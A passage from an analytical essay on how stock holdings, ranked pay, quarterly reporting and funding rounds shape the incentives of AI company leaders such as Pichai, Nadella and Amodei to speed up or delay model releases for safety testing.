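| Suleyman | Vesting period of his Microsoft stock | 10 years | Reported |
| Suleyman | Value of his pay package | – | Unknown |

### How little one division moves the share price

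We can estimate how strongly stock rewards the two men's decisions without knowing how much they hold. Microsoft's outside shareholders held stock worth about $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025. Suppose Suleyman released a model early and this added $10 billion to the company's value. Even this extraordinary success would raise the share price by only about 0.28%, or $1.35. If he held $100 million of Microsoft stock, he would gain about $280,000.

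If his division were a separate company worth $100 billion and he held $100 million of its shares instead, the same decision would raise their value by 10%, earning him $10 million. Whatever the size of his holding, its value would change 36 times as much as it would if he held stock in the parent company.

A careless release that cost Microsoft $10 billion would likewise reduce the value of his Microsoft stock by only about $280,000. The stock therefore gives him little reason either to hurry or to be careful.

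Investors also can't easily tell how well a division is doing. Microsoft reports its results in three segments, none of which is specific to AI. The business version of Copilot is in the segment that includes Office, while AI services sold through Azure are in the cloud segment.

DeepMind's UK company gets its revenue from research and development for other Alphabet companies, at prices that include a profit margin. In 2024 its revenue fell from £1,527 million to £1,325 million, while its profit rose from £113 million to £174 million. Both figures depend on how Alphabet's companies charge one another, so an outsider can learn little from them about whether DeepMind's models improved.

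However, the share price can react strongly to news about an AI laboratory. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on news of the August reshuffle, according to Nolan, while SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026) put the fall at more than 4%. An employee with $100 million of Alphabet stock would have lost $4 million to $5 million in a day.

It is hard to know what investors were reacting to. Alphabet announced Jeff Dean's departure on the same day, and its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had already missed its June launch target. Some of the fall may also have been ordinary market movement. At most, the episode suggests that investors care who runs the laboratory, though they are much less likely to notice whether that person spends two more weeks testing a model.

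### Budgets, promotion and retention

A division head also depends on things the chief executive controls more directly, such as budget, computing power, promotion and new stock grants. These may influence the leader's decisions more than the stock the leader already has.

Microsoft told investors that it is managing constraints on its computing capacity and may change how it allocates that capacity. Azure cannot rent customers the chips that are training Suleyman's models, so he has to persuade Nadella that the models are worth it. Nadella's measures include evaluation scores and lower costs. Safety testing can use some of the same chips and delay the results that would justify his next request for chips. At Google, Pichai told staff in August that "we have to continue to move fast and with clear purpose."

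Promotion may be a larger incentive. In *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers linked the August changes to who will succeed Pichai, whose pay is worth $391 million at target over three years. If becoming chief executive raised someone's pay by $300 million, each extra percentage point in their chance of getting the job would be worth $3 million, more than ten times what Suleyman would gain from the $10 billion decision in the example above. This incentive probably applies more to Kavukcuoglu than to Hassabis, who has just given up a management job.

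A *retention grant* is extra stock that a company gives employees to discourage them from leaving, and its size depends partly on what rivals would pay. Google has good reason to offer such grants, having recently lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. DeepMind lists retaining talent among its principal risks. To attract high offers from rivals, a leader needs a strong reputation, which probably comes mainly from building impressive models. A record of careful releases could also help if the rival cares about safety.

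Some of these incentives favor caution. A release that visibly harmed people could end the career of the person responsible, even if it barely affected a $3.6 trillion company. The threat is weaker when the harm appears slowly or is hard to trace to a particular model.

Alphabet could tie the pay of Google DeepMind's head more closely to the laboratory's results by granting units in it, like the Waymo and Wing units it gave Pichai. Alphabet would first have to estimate what the laboratory is worth, because DeepMind works for the rest of Alphabet and, unlike Isomorphic, has no outside investors to help set a price. Like any larger stake, the units would also increase the reward for a release that was profitable but harmful to outsiders.

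According to Nolan, Dean said when he left Google to co-found his new company that operating outside a public company gives a team room to make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interests. An employed leader who wanted to delay a profitable model for the public's benefit would need that freedom, and more stock would not provide it.

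## How much each leader's wealth moves with the company's value

Economists measure wealth-performance sensitivity in several ways, and the size of the gap between employed leaders and founder-owners depends on the measure. Amodei gains about 43 times as much as Pichai when each man's company rises in value by the same number of dollars, but only about 21 times as much when each company rises by the same percentage. Musk gains far more than either of them on both measures.

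### Three ways to measure the link

Suppose a leader owns a fraction α of a company worth V and earns w in a normal year. The three measures are:

- Gain per $1,000 added to the company's value = $1,000 × α
- Gain per 1% rise in the company's value = 1% × α × V
- Gain per 1% rise, scaled by annual pay = (1% × α × V) ÷ w

Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy used the first measure in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990). They estimated that the wealth of a large US company's chief executive changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholder wealth. This included the effects of pay, stock options and the risk of dismissal, but most of it came from shares the executive already owned. They thought the figure was surprisingly low.

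Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman replied in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* (1998) that a tiny fraction of a very large company is still worth a lot of money. They used the second measure, how many dollars an executive gains when the company's value rises by a given percentage.

In *A Multiplicative Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium* (2009), Alex Edmans, Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier divided an executive's gain in wealth when the company's value rises by the executive's annual pay. Executives of larger companies are usually richer, so it may take more money to influence them. Dividing by pay allows for this, and the economists found that the result did not vary systematically with company size.

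The measures can rank the same two people differently. Suppose one executive owns 1% of a $10 billion company and another owns 0.1% of a $1 trillion company. If each company's value rises by $1,000, the first executive gains $10 and the second gains $1. If each rises by 1%, the first gains $1 million and the second gains $10 million. If the second also earns 20 times as much a year as the first, the measure scaled by annual pay puts the first ahead again.

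The most useful measure depends on the decision. A company that spends $100 million on extra safety tests loses the same amount whatever its size, so the first measure shows what the tests cost its leader. A delay to the company's main product is more likely to change its value by some percentage, so the second measure is more useful for that decision. The third is a rough guide to how much a gain would matter to the leader, given the leader's income.

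### What each person holds

Alphabet pays its executives in Class C stock, which carries no votes. The ownership table in its proxy statement covers only the voting classes, so it omits the stock Pichai has earned this way. Alphabet delivered about 1.64 million Class C shares to him in 2025 and 1.35 million in February 2026, before tax. He gives up some shares to pay tax and sells others, but he may also have kept some from earlier years, so three million shares is a reasonable estimate of what he owns. The Alphabet stock in his 2026 award adds about 700,000 units at target.

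A working estimate of Nadella's holdings is one million Microsoft shares, including unvested awards. That equals about six years of stock grants the size of his fiscal 2025 grant.

Larry Page is an example of a founder with a stake in Pichai's company, though he is not an AI leader. His super-voting Class B shares are roughly 3% of Alphabet. In 2014 Google gave its shareholders one Class C share for each share they held, so Page would own about 6% if he had kept all his Class C shares.

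Published figures for Amodei's stake differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* repeated a report that he owned about 2% of the company, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May. At that valuation, a 2% stake was worth $19.3 billion, and a 10% rise in the company's value would have added about $1.9 billion.

In *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, Lichtenberg (2026) calculated from the company's October prospectus that Amodei had about 240.6 million shares on 30 September, or roughly 1.4% of the company. They were worth $14.2 billion at the price investors paid in the spring, so a 10% rise in that price would have added $1.4 billion to his wealth. The other six founders each had almost the same number of shares.

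The 1.4% figure is probably lower than the 2% figure because it is *fully diluted*. It includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those that employees can buy with stock options.

The same difference probably explains two conflicting reports of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gave $1.27 trillion, while *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) gave $1.75 trillion. The stock closed at $97.17, so the lower value implies about 13.1 billion shares. Anthropic issued about 956 million of those in the offering, and without them Amodei's holding would have been almost exactly 2% of the company.

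The higher value matches the fully diluted share count. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported a fully diluted value of about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, which implies about 18 billion shares. Those shares were worth $1.76 trillion at the closing price. The fully diluted count is better for measuring incentives because people with options will share in any increase in value. Amodei's stake is 1.33% of that count, worth $23.4 billion.

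Amodei may have sold some shares in the offering, because the prospectus listed all seven founders as possible sellers. But existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in total (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all of them were his, he would have kept 90% of his stake.

Musk's holding is harder to value because much of it may never become his. He held about 6.42 billion SpaceX shares at the end of June, or 48.4% of the company, according to a US filing reported in 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026). Some of those shares were still subject to vesting conditions (Chowdhury, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, 2026). The August valuation works out at about $141 a share, slightly above the expected offering price of $135 in SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

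According to SpaceX's amended US prospectus (*S-1/A*), one billion of Musk's shares vest only if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. Another 302 million require a different series of market values and data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

Without these 1.3 billion shares, Musk has about 5.1 billion, or 43% of the remaining shares. This is close to the 42% that The Next Web (2026) reported in April, so the two published figures probably differ mainly because only one includes the conditional shares. The table uses the smaller holding.

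| Person | Holding | Gain per $1,000 | Gain per 1% rise | Annual pay | Gain per 1% ÷ annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai | $1.1 billion (estimate) | $0.31 | $11 million | $130 million | 0.08 |
| Nadella | $484 million (estimate) | $0.13 | $4.8 million | $96.5 million | 0.05 |
| Amodei | $23.4 billion | $13 | $234 million | $18 million | 13 |
| Musk | $720 billion | $430 | $7.2 billion | $54,080 | 134,000 |
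| Page | $110–220 billion (estimate) | $30–60 | $1.1–2.2 billion | – | – |

The share prices are from December 2025 for Microsoft, March 2026 for Alphabet, August for SpaceX and November for Anthropic. Alphabet and Microsoft were each worth about $3.6 trillion at those prices. Altman is missing because he told the Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. That would make his direct gain zero, but it is uncertain whether he has since received or been promised any equity.

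These estimates would have to be badly wrong to change the overall comparison. Even if Pichai owned twice as many shares as the table assumes, Amodei would still gain more than ten times as much as Pichai if each man's company rose 1% in value.

Pichai's incentive looks weak by the first measure. For each $1,000 added to Alphabet's value, he gains less than a tenth of the $3.25 that Jensen and Murphy found for executives of much smaller companies. If Alphabet spent $100 million on safety tests and got nothing back, his stock would lose about $31,000 in value. Amodei would lose $1.3 million if Anthropic did the same, and Musk would lose $43 million if SpaceX did.

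In 2026, Amodei's gain per $1,000 of added company value fell from about $14 to $13 because Anthropic issued new shares in its offering. But the higher share price increased what he would gain if the company's value rose 1%, from $142 million to $234 million. He had far more money at risk after the listing, although his smaller percentage stake alone would imply a weaker incentive.

The scaled measure works badly for founders. Musk's ratio of 134,000 mostly reflects his low salary, which SpaceX originally tied to California's minimum for certain salaried employees. According to Courtney Yu of the pay research firm Equilar, founders who run companies can live off the equity they already own and typically take little annual pay. Yu's comment and the figure for Amodei's pay both come from KSL's *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*.

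The ratio also depends on how one counts an employee's pay. The table spreads the target value of Pichai's 2026 award over three years. If it used the $10.9 million that Alphabet reported for 2025, a year when he received no grant, his ratio would be about 1 instead of 0.08.

### Amodei's pledge to give most of it away

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charitable causes. If Amodei counts only the 20% he intends to keep, a 1% rise in Anthropic's value earns him $47 million, or about $2.70 for each $1,000 the company gains. That is slightly less than the average Jensen and Murphy found for ordinary chief executives.

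It is unclear whether this is the right way to count. Someone who wants to fund a cause may care as much about an extra $187 million for it as about money to spend on themselves. The pledge also leaves Amodei with most of the shares for now. According to Lichtenberg, only about 4.6 million of the shares he votes are already in donor-advised funds, which hold money irrevocably committed to charity.

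The pledge would therefore weaken his financial incentive only if he cares mainly about his own consumption. In that case, the incentive was probably already weak, since losing half of $23.4 billion would hardly affect how he lives. The same is true of Musk and Page. Dollar measures may overstate how much money motivates people who already have more than they can spend, though many founders also treat their company's value as a measure of their success.

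Amodei's employees also have large stakes. According to Cameron, they held options and other equity worth more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price, and the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If current staff hold all of that equity, a 1% fall in its value would cost them each an average of about $500,000. If delaying a model caused such a fall, the founder would have to explain the loss to the people building the model, most of whom are much less wealthy than he is.

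### Units, shares and the freedom to sell

The table shows every holding as if its value moved in line with the share price. This is true of Pichai's GSUs until they vest, provided he stays. But the number of his performance units can double or fall to zero, depending on Alphabet's rank in the S&P 100.

A tranche of Pichai's award would pay nothing if Alphabet's shareholder return ranked at the 14th percentile of the index over the whole period, and double if it ranked at the 94th. Both outcomes are realistic, since Alphabet ranked at the 94th percentile in 2021, the 14th in 2022, the 87th in 2023, the 73rd in 2024 and the 95th in 2025. Each tranche covers two or three years, so a single bad year need not ruin it.

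US companies must also publish a figure called "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of stock an executive has not yet received. Pichai's was $267 million in 2021, $116 million in 2022 and $214 million in 2025. In 2022 the average for Alphabet's other top executives was about –$15 million, because their unvested stock lost so much value. Employed leaders can therefore lose a lot when shareholders do, although their loss is in the value of stock they had yet to receive, not in money they had invested.

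Amodei already owns about 99% of the shares in his total, directly or through trusts, and the rest are options and restricted stock units close to vesting. He also has a share in the founders' special voting stock, but according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that stock has no economic rights, so it adds nothing to his wealth.

Musk's conditional shares reward growth in SpaceX's value in steps of $500 billion. In August, the company's value was already above the first three thresholds for the larger award, but those shares are worth nothing to him without the Mars colony. The smaller award is more closely related to AI because it gives him a personal reason to build enormous computing capacity in space. It includes no similar reward for using that capacity safely.

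How easily a leader can sell their shares also matters. Before a company lists, a founder usually has few chances to sell, and one who can't sell will bear the consequences of a bad decision even if they see the problem coming. The founder must also value their shares by the price from the latest private funding round, which can be misleading. For example, the investors who paid $58.90 a share for Anthropic received preferred stock with rights that the founders' shares lacked.

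A listing gradually removes that constraint. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. In this respect, the founders of listed companies are becoming more like Pichai, who can sell most of his stock once it vests.

People who own many different assets lose a smaller part of their wealth when one company does badly. Most of Amodei's fortune is probably in Anthropic, so a 10% fall in its shares would make him nearly 10% poorer. Besides his SpaceX shares, Musk owned just under 20% of Tesla in June, a stake worth around $200 billion or more. SpaceX makes up at most about four-fifths of the two holdings combined, so a 10% fall in its shares would reduce their total value by at most about 8%.

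Pichai has had more opportunity to diversify his wealth. The stock that vested in 2025 alone was worth $336 million when he received it, and he could have sold shares and put the after-tax proceeds into other investments. Economists usually expect people with most of their wealth in one company to be more cautious about risks to it. By that reasoning, Amodei should worry more than Pichai both about a disaster that would destroy his company and about losing ground to a competitor.

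### Whether ranked pay favors a joint delay

Pichai's performance units could also affect whether he would rather delay a model alone or together with competitors. The value of one tranche is:

target units × payout multiple × share price

Suppose Alphabet holds back a Gemini model for safety reasons while its competitors release theirs. If investors dislike the delay, Alphabet's share price falls and so does its rank, which lowers the payout multiple. If every company it is ranked against accepted a similar loss, Alphabet's share price would still fall but its rank would not. Under the plan, Pichai therefore seems to lose more money by acting alone than by acting with others.

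This is an inference from the terms of the award, and neither Alphabet nor the economists above have made it. To test it, suppose a tranche is on course for the 65th percentile, where it pays 150% of target and is worth $94.5 million. Suppose too that each 1% fall in Alphabet's share price lets 1% of the companies in the index overtake it, and that a tenth of the index consists of AI developers that might join a delay.

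| What happens | Alphabet's share price | Percentile rank | Pichai's loss on the tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet delays alone | –2% | 63 | $8.1 million |
| All AI developers in the index delay, with the same fall in price | –2% | 63.2 | $7.4 million |
| They all delay, but the price falls less because customers have nowhere else to go | –1% | 64.1 | $3.8 million |
| Every company in the index falls equally | –2% | 65 | $1.9 million |

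The ranking does make a delay by Alphabet alone more expensive for Pichai. A 2% fall in the share price would directly cost him $1.9 million, and the lower rank would cost him another $6.2 million. The ranking also means that the table in the previous part understates his incentive to raise the share price. With both tranches at the 65th percentile, a 1% rise would earn him about $18 million, not $11 million.

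But a joint delay protects his rank much less than the simple argument suggests. If Alphabet's share price falls by the same 2%, he loses only about $600,000 less when other AI developers delay too. Most companies in the S&P 100 are not building advanced AI models, so banks, drug makers and retailers could still overtake Alphabet during an industry-wide delay. The strong version of the argument holds only if those companies lose value too.

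The main benefit of acting together is that Alphabet's own share price would probably fall less. In the third row, Pichai loses less than half as much as when Alphabet acts alone, but an ordinary shareholder's loss also halves, from 2% to 1%. Ranked pay makes both kinds of delay more expensive but hardly changes how attractive one is compared with the other.

The effect also depends on Alphabet's starting rank. Above the 75th percentile, where the last tranche finished, a small drop in rank costs Pichai nothing because the payout is already at its maximum. Between the 25th and 55th percentiles, each lost place costs him about a third as much as it does in the table. Nadella's stock award also depends on relative shareholder return, but less so, because business goals determine the initial result and return relative to the S&P 500 only adjusts it.

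The comparison does not directly include some of Alphabet's closest competitors. OpenAI is private, and neither SpaceX nor Anthropic was publicly traded when the performance periods began in January 2026. If customers left Gemini for Claude, Anthropic's gain would not by itself push Alphabet down the ranking.

It could do so indirectly through Amazon, which is in the index and owns part of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on that investment in the first quarter of 2026. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so if Anthropic benefited from a Gemini delay, Alphabet would recover a little of its loss.

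### Harm that spreads across the index

The ranking adds no penalty for harm that hits every company in the index equally, as in the last row of the table above. Harm that falls mainly on other companies could even increase Pichai's payout. Suppose criminals used a Gemini model to attack several banks, and enough of the banks fell behind Alphabet in the ranking to raise it from the 65th percentile to the 68th. The tranche would then pay 165% of target instead of 150%, an extra $9.5 million at the grant price. Investors might well blame Alphabet and sell its shares, which would reverse the effect. But if they could not trace the attack to Gemini, Pichai would receive the larger payout.

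No one would plan for this effect, and an executive is unlikely to notice it. It matters more as a flaw in using relative return to align a leader's interests with those of shareholders in general. When bank stocks fall, an investor who owns the whole index loses money, while Pichai's payout multiple rises.

### How much other revenue cushions a delay

These examples assume that a delay lowers Alphabet's share price by 1% or 2%, but the real effect could be much smaller. Alphabet made a net profit of $132 billion in 2025, and Search advertising brings in money whether or not the next Gemini model is on time. If a delay cost $1 billion in profit, the loss would be less than 1% of that total.

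Cloud computing revenue is less reliable protection against the effects of a late AI model. Microsoft earned $168.9 billion of its $281.7 billion in fiscal 2025 revenue from what it calls Microsoft Cloud, but some of those customers are paying for AI services and could go elsewhere if a model is late. Still, a cloud company can earn money from its competitors' models. Amazon sells Claude to its business customers, and Fortune reported that Anthropic had promised to pay Amazon over $100 billion for computing power within ten years.

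A delay could also affect investors' expectations beyond one year's profit. They might decide that Google is falling behind in AI and lower their estimate of what Search will earn in the 2030s. The share price fell 4% to 5% on the day of the August reshuffle, which suggests that AI news can have a large effect on it, though several things happened at once.

Anthropic sells little besides AI, so a setback would be much harder for it to absorb. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's Saïd Business School, told Cameron that the company had only just started making an operating profit, "on thin margins". If a similar delay reduced Anthropic's value by 5% and Alphabet's by 0.5%, Amodei would lose about $1.2 billion, and Pichai would lose about $5.5 million before any effect on his rank. Amodei's loss would be more than 200 times Pichai's, compared with 21 times if both companies' values fell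 by the same percentage.

A founder-owner in Amodei's position therefore has a much stronger financial reason than Pichai to want competitors to slow down at the same time, even though nobody ranks Amodei's pay. Anthropic's statements to investors are consistent with this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would adopt the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did.

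Amodei describes the company's conduct more favorably. In an interview on the day of the listing, he compared AI development to a car that could go 200 miles an hour, and said Anthropic had chosen to drive at about 90 and spend the rest of its capacity on safety. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic is willing to slow down somewhat on its own but not enough to lose its place at the frontier. Someone who sincerely believes that delaying alone would just hand the lead to a less careful company would also prefer that companies act together, so this preference is not good evidence that money is driving the decision.

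## Quarterly results, funding rounds and the time horizon of decisions

Listed US companies publish their results every three months, and critics have long argued that this makes their leaders impatient. If the critics are right, Pichai and Nadella have more reason than the founder of a private laboratory to cut work that pays off slowly, such as research into the risks of future models. The evidence partly supports this, but a private company can also be under pressure if it needs investors' money, and most founder-led laboratories need a lot of money.

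### Why managers inflate earnings when nobody is fooled

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, gave the standard account of short-termism. Many economists thought that managers had nothing to gain from sacrificing the future for this year's earnings, because investors would see through the trick. Stein showed that managers may do it even when investors do see through it. His argument has six steps:

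1. A company's earnings have a lasting part, which depends on how good the business is, and a temporary part. Investors see only the total, so they treat high earnings today as a sign of high earnings later.
2. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers. Each extra dollar means giving up a better investment than the last.
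3. Managers care partly about today's share price, perhaps because they plan to sell some shares or because the company needs to issue new ones.
4. If investors took the reported figure at face value, an extra dollar of earnings would raise their forecasts for every later year, and the company's value could rise by several dollars. Managers are therefore tempted to inflate earnings.
5. Investors know this and allow for it when they value the company.
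6. A manager who stopped would report less than investors expected, and they would take the shortfall as bad news about the business. So the inflation continues.

Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each follow their own interests end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The company gives up good investments, and its share price is no higher than it would have been if everyone had expected honest figures.

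The model also gives the lowest return that a manager will accept on an investment outsiders can't see. Let *r* be the return shareholders require, π the fraction of their shares that managers sell each year, and *a* the amount by which an extra dollar of current earnings raises forecasts of later earnings. Then:

1 + minimum return = (1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + π*a* ÷ *r*)

If managers never sell their shares, π is zero and they accept any project that returns more than *r*, which is what shareholders want. If *r* is 10%, *a* is 0.5 and managers sell 1% of their shares a year, the minimum return rises to about 17%. They would then reject a project returning 14%, even though it would make shareholders richer.

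Stein also used π to represent a company's need to raise money by issuing stock. Alphabet and Microsoft have large profits to invest, so their π should be low. But they are mature businesses, and investors can learn a lot from their current earnings, so their *a* is high.

A young AI laboratory, by contrast, has a low *a* because its future depends on products that don't exist yet, and a high π because it constantly needs new money. If *a* were 0.1 and π were 5%, the minimum return would be about 22%, higher than in the example above. These numbers are invented, but they show how a start-up could be more short-sighted than a listed giant.

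Stein quoted a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic only recently began making an operating profit, so its investors may now watch its earnings more closely.

Safety work is vulnerable to this kind of cut. Stein argued that managers are more likely to sacrifice spending that outsiders can't separate from ordinary running costs than spending that shows up clearly in the accounts, such as a new factory. Investors can see a data center much more easily than a few extra weeks of testing.

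However, the theory covers only safety work that would eventually benefit shareholders, not work that prevents external harm the company would never pay for.

### Evidence that listed companies are less patient

Finance executives admit to the behavior Stein described. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20 more. About 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this lost a little value. To smooth earnings, 78% would give up some value, but only 26% would give up a moderate or large amount.

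The survey also described a project that would return 16% when the company's capital cost 12%. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, and at 59% if the project would make it miss them by ten cents a share. At technology companies, the average chance of going ahead despite the miss was only 51%.

Executives said they worried more about their reputations than their bonuses. One told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." That fear should be weaker for a founder whom shareholders can't remove. But the 46 responses from private companies were much like the others, and 86% of them said they would cut discretionary spending to meet a target. Private companies were also especially concerned about keeping their promises to lenders, so they had outsiders to satisfy. Only about a tenth of the executives approached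 took part, and their answers may differ from what they do.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared listed US companies with similar private ones, using more than 400,000 annual observations of private companies from 2001 to 2011. Private companies invested more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in their opportunities. Listed companies whose share prices did not react to earnings news were as responsive as private ones. This supports Stein's explanation, since managers can't gain from inflating earnings if earnings news doesn't move the share price.

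When executives' stock vests also matters. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) studied 26,724 quarters in the tenures of US chief executives. Companies usually set vesting dates years in advance, so when a large amount of stock vests in one quarter, it is unlikely to be a response to that quarter's investment opportunities.

One study found that when more stock vested, chief executives sold more and their companies' investment grew more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the value of vesting stock was associated with a fall in investment growth equal to 0.2% of the company's assets a year (about $1.8 million at the median company), or 11% of average investment. Companies also became more likely to publish optimistic earnings guidance, and chief executives tended to sell soon afterwards.

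The cuts might have been good for shareholders if the chief executives had been overspending. Edmans and colleagues found no sign of a wider improvement in efficiency, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The effect was generally weaker at larger companies, and Pichai's stock vests monthly, so he would not gain unusually much from a high share price in any single quarter.

### What changes after a company lists

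A company may already be past its creative peak when it goes public, so simply comparing its work before and after would be misleading. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore compared technology companies that completed a listing with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Companies often withdrew because the Nasdaq fell shortly after they filed, which had little to do with the quality of their research.

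In *Innovator's Dilemma*, a later account of the study, Bernstein (2017) reported a sample of nearly 2,000 companies. Over the five years after listing, the average quality of a company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell about 40% relative to companies that stayed private. Inventors became about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of work by those who stayed fell 48%. The listed companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies, which supplied about 30% of their patents.

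The drop was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board, as Nadella does. Bernstein took this as a sign that managers with more secure jobs take more risks. The overall decline may also have causes other than stock market pressure. A listing makes early employees rich enough to leave, and it spreads the profits from any new breakthrough among more shareholders. Anthropic now faces both problems.

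Using US tax records, however, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) found in *Investment differences between public and private firms* that listed companies invested roughly 50% more in research and development, relative to their assets, than similar private ones. An earlier version of the paper, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), found that companies devoted a larger share of their investment to research after listing and a smaller share after going private.

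Access to money is one likely reason. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, a study of the natural gas industry, linked listed companies' ability to raise capital with their strong response to new opportunities. These companies raised outside capital averaging 15% of their total assets when gas prices were high and 6% when prices were low. Training large AI models is also extremely expensive, so natural gas companies may be a better comparison for AI companies than the average company.

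These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a company can spend more on research while choosing safer projects. In *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, Gao, Hsu and Li (2018) found that listed companies' patents relied more on existing knowledge than private companies' patents and were less likely to be in new classes of technology. They concluded that shorter investment horizons were an important reason. This suggests that a stock market listing may affect which research an AI company pays for more than it reduces the research budget.

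### AI spending as a test of investors' patience

Alphabet and Microsoft appear willing to invest heavily. In February 2026, Alphabet told investors it planned $175 billion to $185 billion of capital spending that year, about twice as much as in 2025 and more than its net profit for 2025. Its shares closed less than 1% lower the next day. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on equipment in its last fiscal year, also betting on demand that had not yet fully appeared.

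Microsoft's investors were less relaxed. On 28 January 2026, the company reported that Azure had grown 39% in the latest quarter, roughly what analysts expected, and that its quarterly capital spending had risen by about two-thirds to $37.5 billion. The shares fell 10% the next day, cutting Microsoft's market value by about $357 billion.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that Azure would have grown more than 40% if it had received all the new chips. Microsoft had kept some for its own products and research, accepting slower growth in the figure investors watched most closely in return for later benefits. Investors worried about Microsoft's spending, and also about its disclosure that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its contracted future revenue from business customers.

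The investment paid off despite the fall. In the quarter to September 2026, Azure grew 48% and total revenue reached $92.3 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Analysts had expected $90.75 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft earnings preview*). Contracted future revenue from business customers was $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier. A leader who had cut spending in January to please investors might have missed some of that growth.

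Two days before announcing those results, Microsoft offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees. The offers came too late to improve that quarter's earnings, but they could lower later costs. Cutting staff while protecting spending on data centers is consistent with Stein's theory, because investors can't easily see the value of the experience that leaves with an employee. But Microsoft may also have needed fewer people.

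A change in Microsoft's financial reporting may make the pressure on its AI researchers more direct. Since October the company has reported two segments instead of three, and it now discloses Azure's revenue every quarter. Suleyman's models compete with Azure's customers for chips, and investors can now see Azure's growth more clearly, though they still can't see what the research is worth.

Stein pointed out that a listed company can be short-sighted even if its share price rises when it announces investments, contrary to what some economists argue. If managers pursue only projects with unusually high returns, each announcement is good news, and the share price rises even though the company is investing too little.

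AI spending is also a poor test of his theory because data centers are visible. Investors may approve of $180 billion of construction without noticing that a manager has shortened a testing program to meet a launch date. Some of the construction may even be a response to short-term pressure, if investors punish any company that appears to be falling behind.

### Bard and Copilot

Alphabet's launch of Bard, its first public answer to ChatGPT, shows how quickly investors can punish a listed company. Investors already feared that OpenAI and Microsoft had overtaken Google when Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology. On 8 February, Reuters reported that a Google advertisement showed Bard making a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% that day,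 and the company lost about $100 billion in market value.

CNBC reported that some employees criticized the launch on an internal forum, where one post called it "rushed, botched, and myopic." Google asked staff to test Bard, then opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, six weeks after the advertisement. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind under Hassabis.

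The lesson for an employed leader is to test more carefully if investors disliked the error itself, but to move faster if they saw it as proof that Google was behind. Google did some of both, but it didn't wait long. Alphabet would have faced this pressure even if it reported its results once a year, because the pressure had nothing to do with quarterly earnings.

Investors can also sue. In June 2026, *Investors say Microsoft inflated Copilot's success and OpenAI partnership* (Okemwa, 2026) reported on a shareholder lawsuit that accused Microsoft of making overly optimistic claims about Copilot and its partnership with OpenAI. The shareholders also alleged that Microsoft hid weakness in Azure, its cloud business, while it spent billions on AI infrastructure.

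Nadella had moved Copilot out of Suleyman's control in March, before the lawsuit, so the suit did not prompt Microsoft's main change to the product that year. Its larger effect may be on what executives say. Shareholder suits make it riskier to exaggerate how well an AI product is selling, which should reduce one kind of short-termism. But they don't compensate outsiders whom the product harms, and they do little to deter a company from releasing a dangerous model if it describes the model's sales accurately.

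### Funding rounds in place of quarterly reports

A private laboratory doesn't have to publish quarterly earnings, but it must still persuade investors to pay for its next models. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. These rounds were five and then three months apart, so Amodei was seeking investors' approval almost as often as Pichai.

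Private investors can also attach conditions that ordinary shareholders can't. When the Japanese company SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, the terms allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October.

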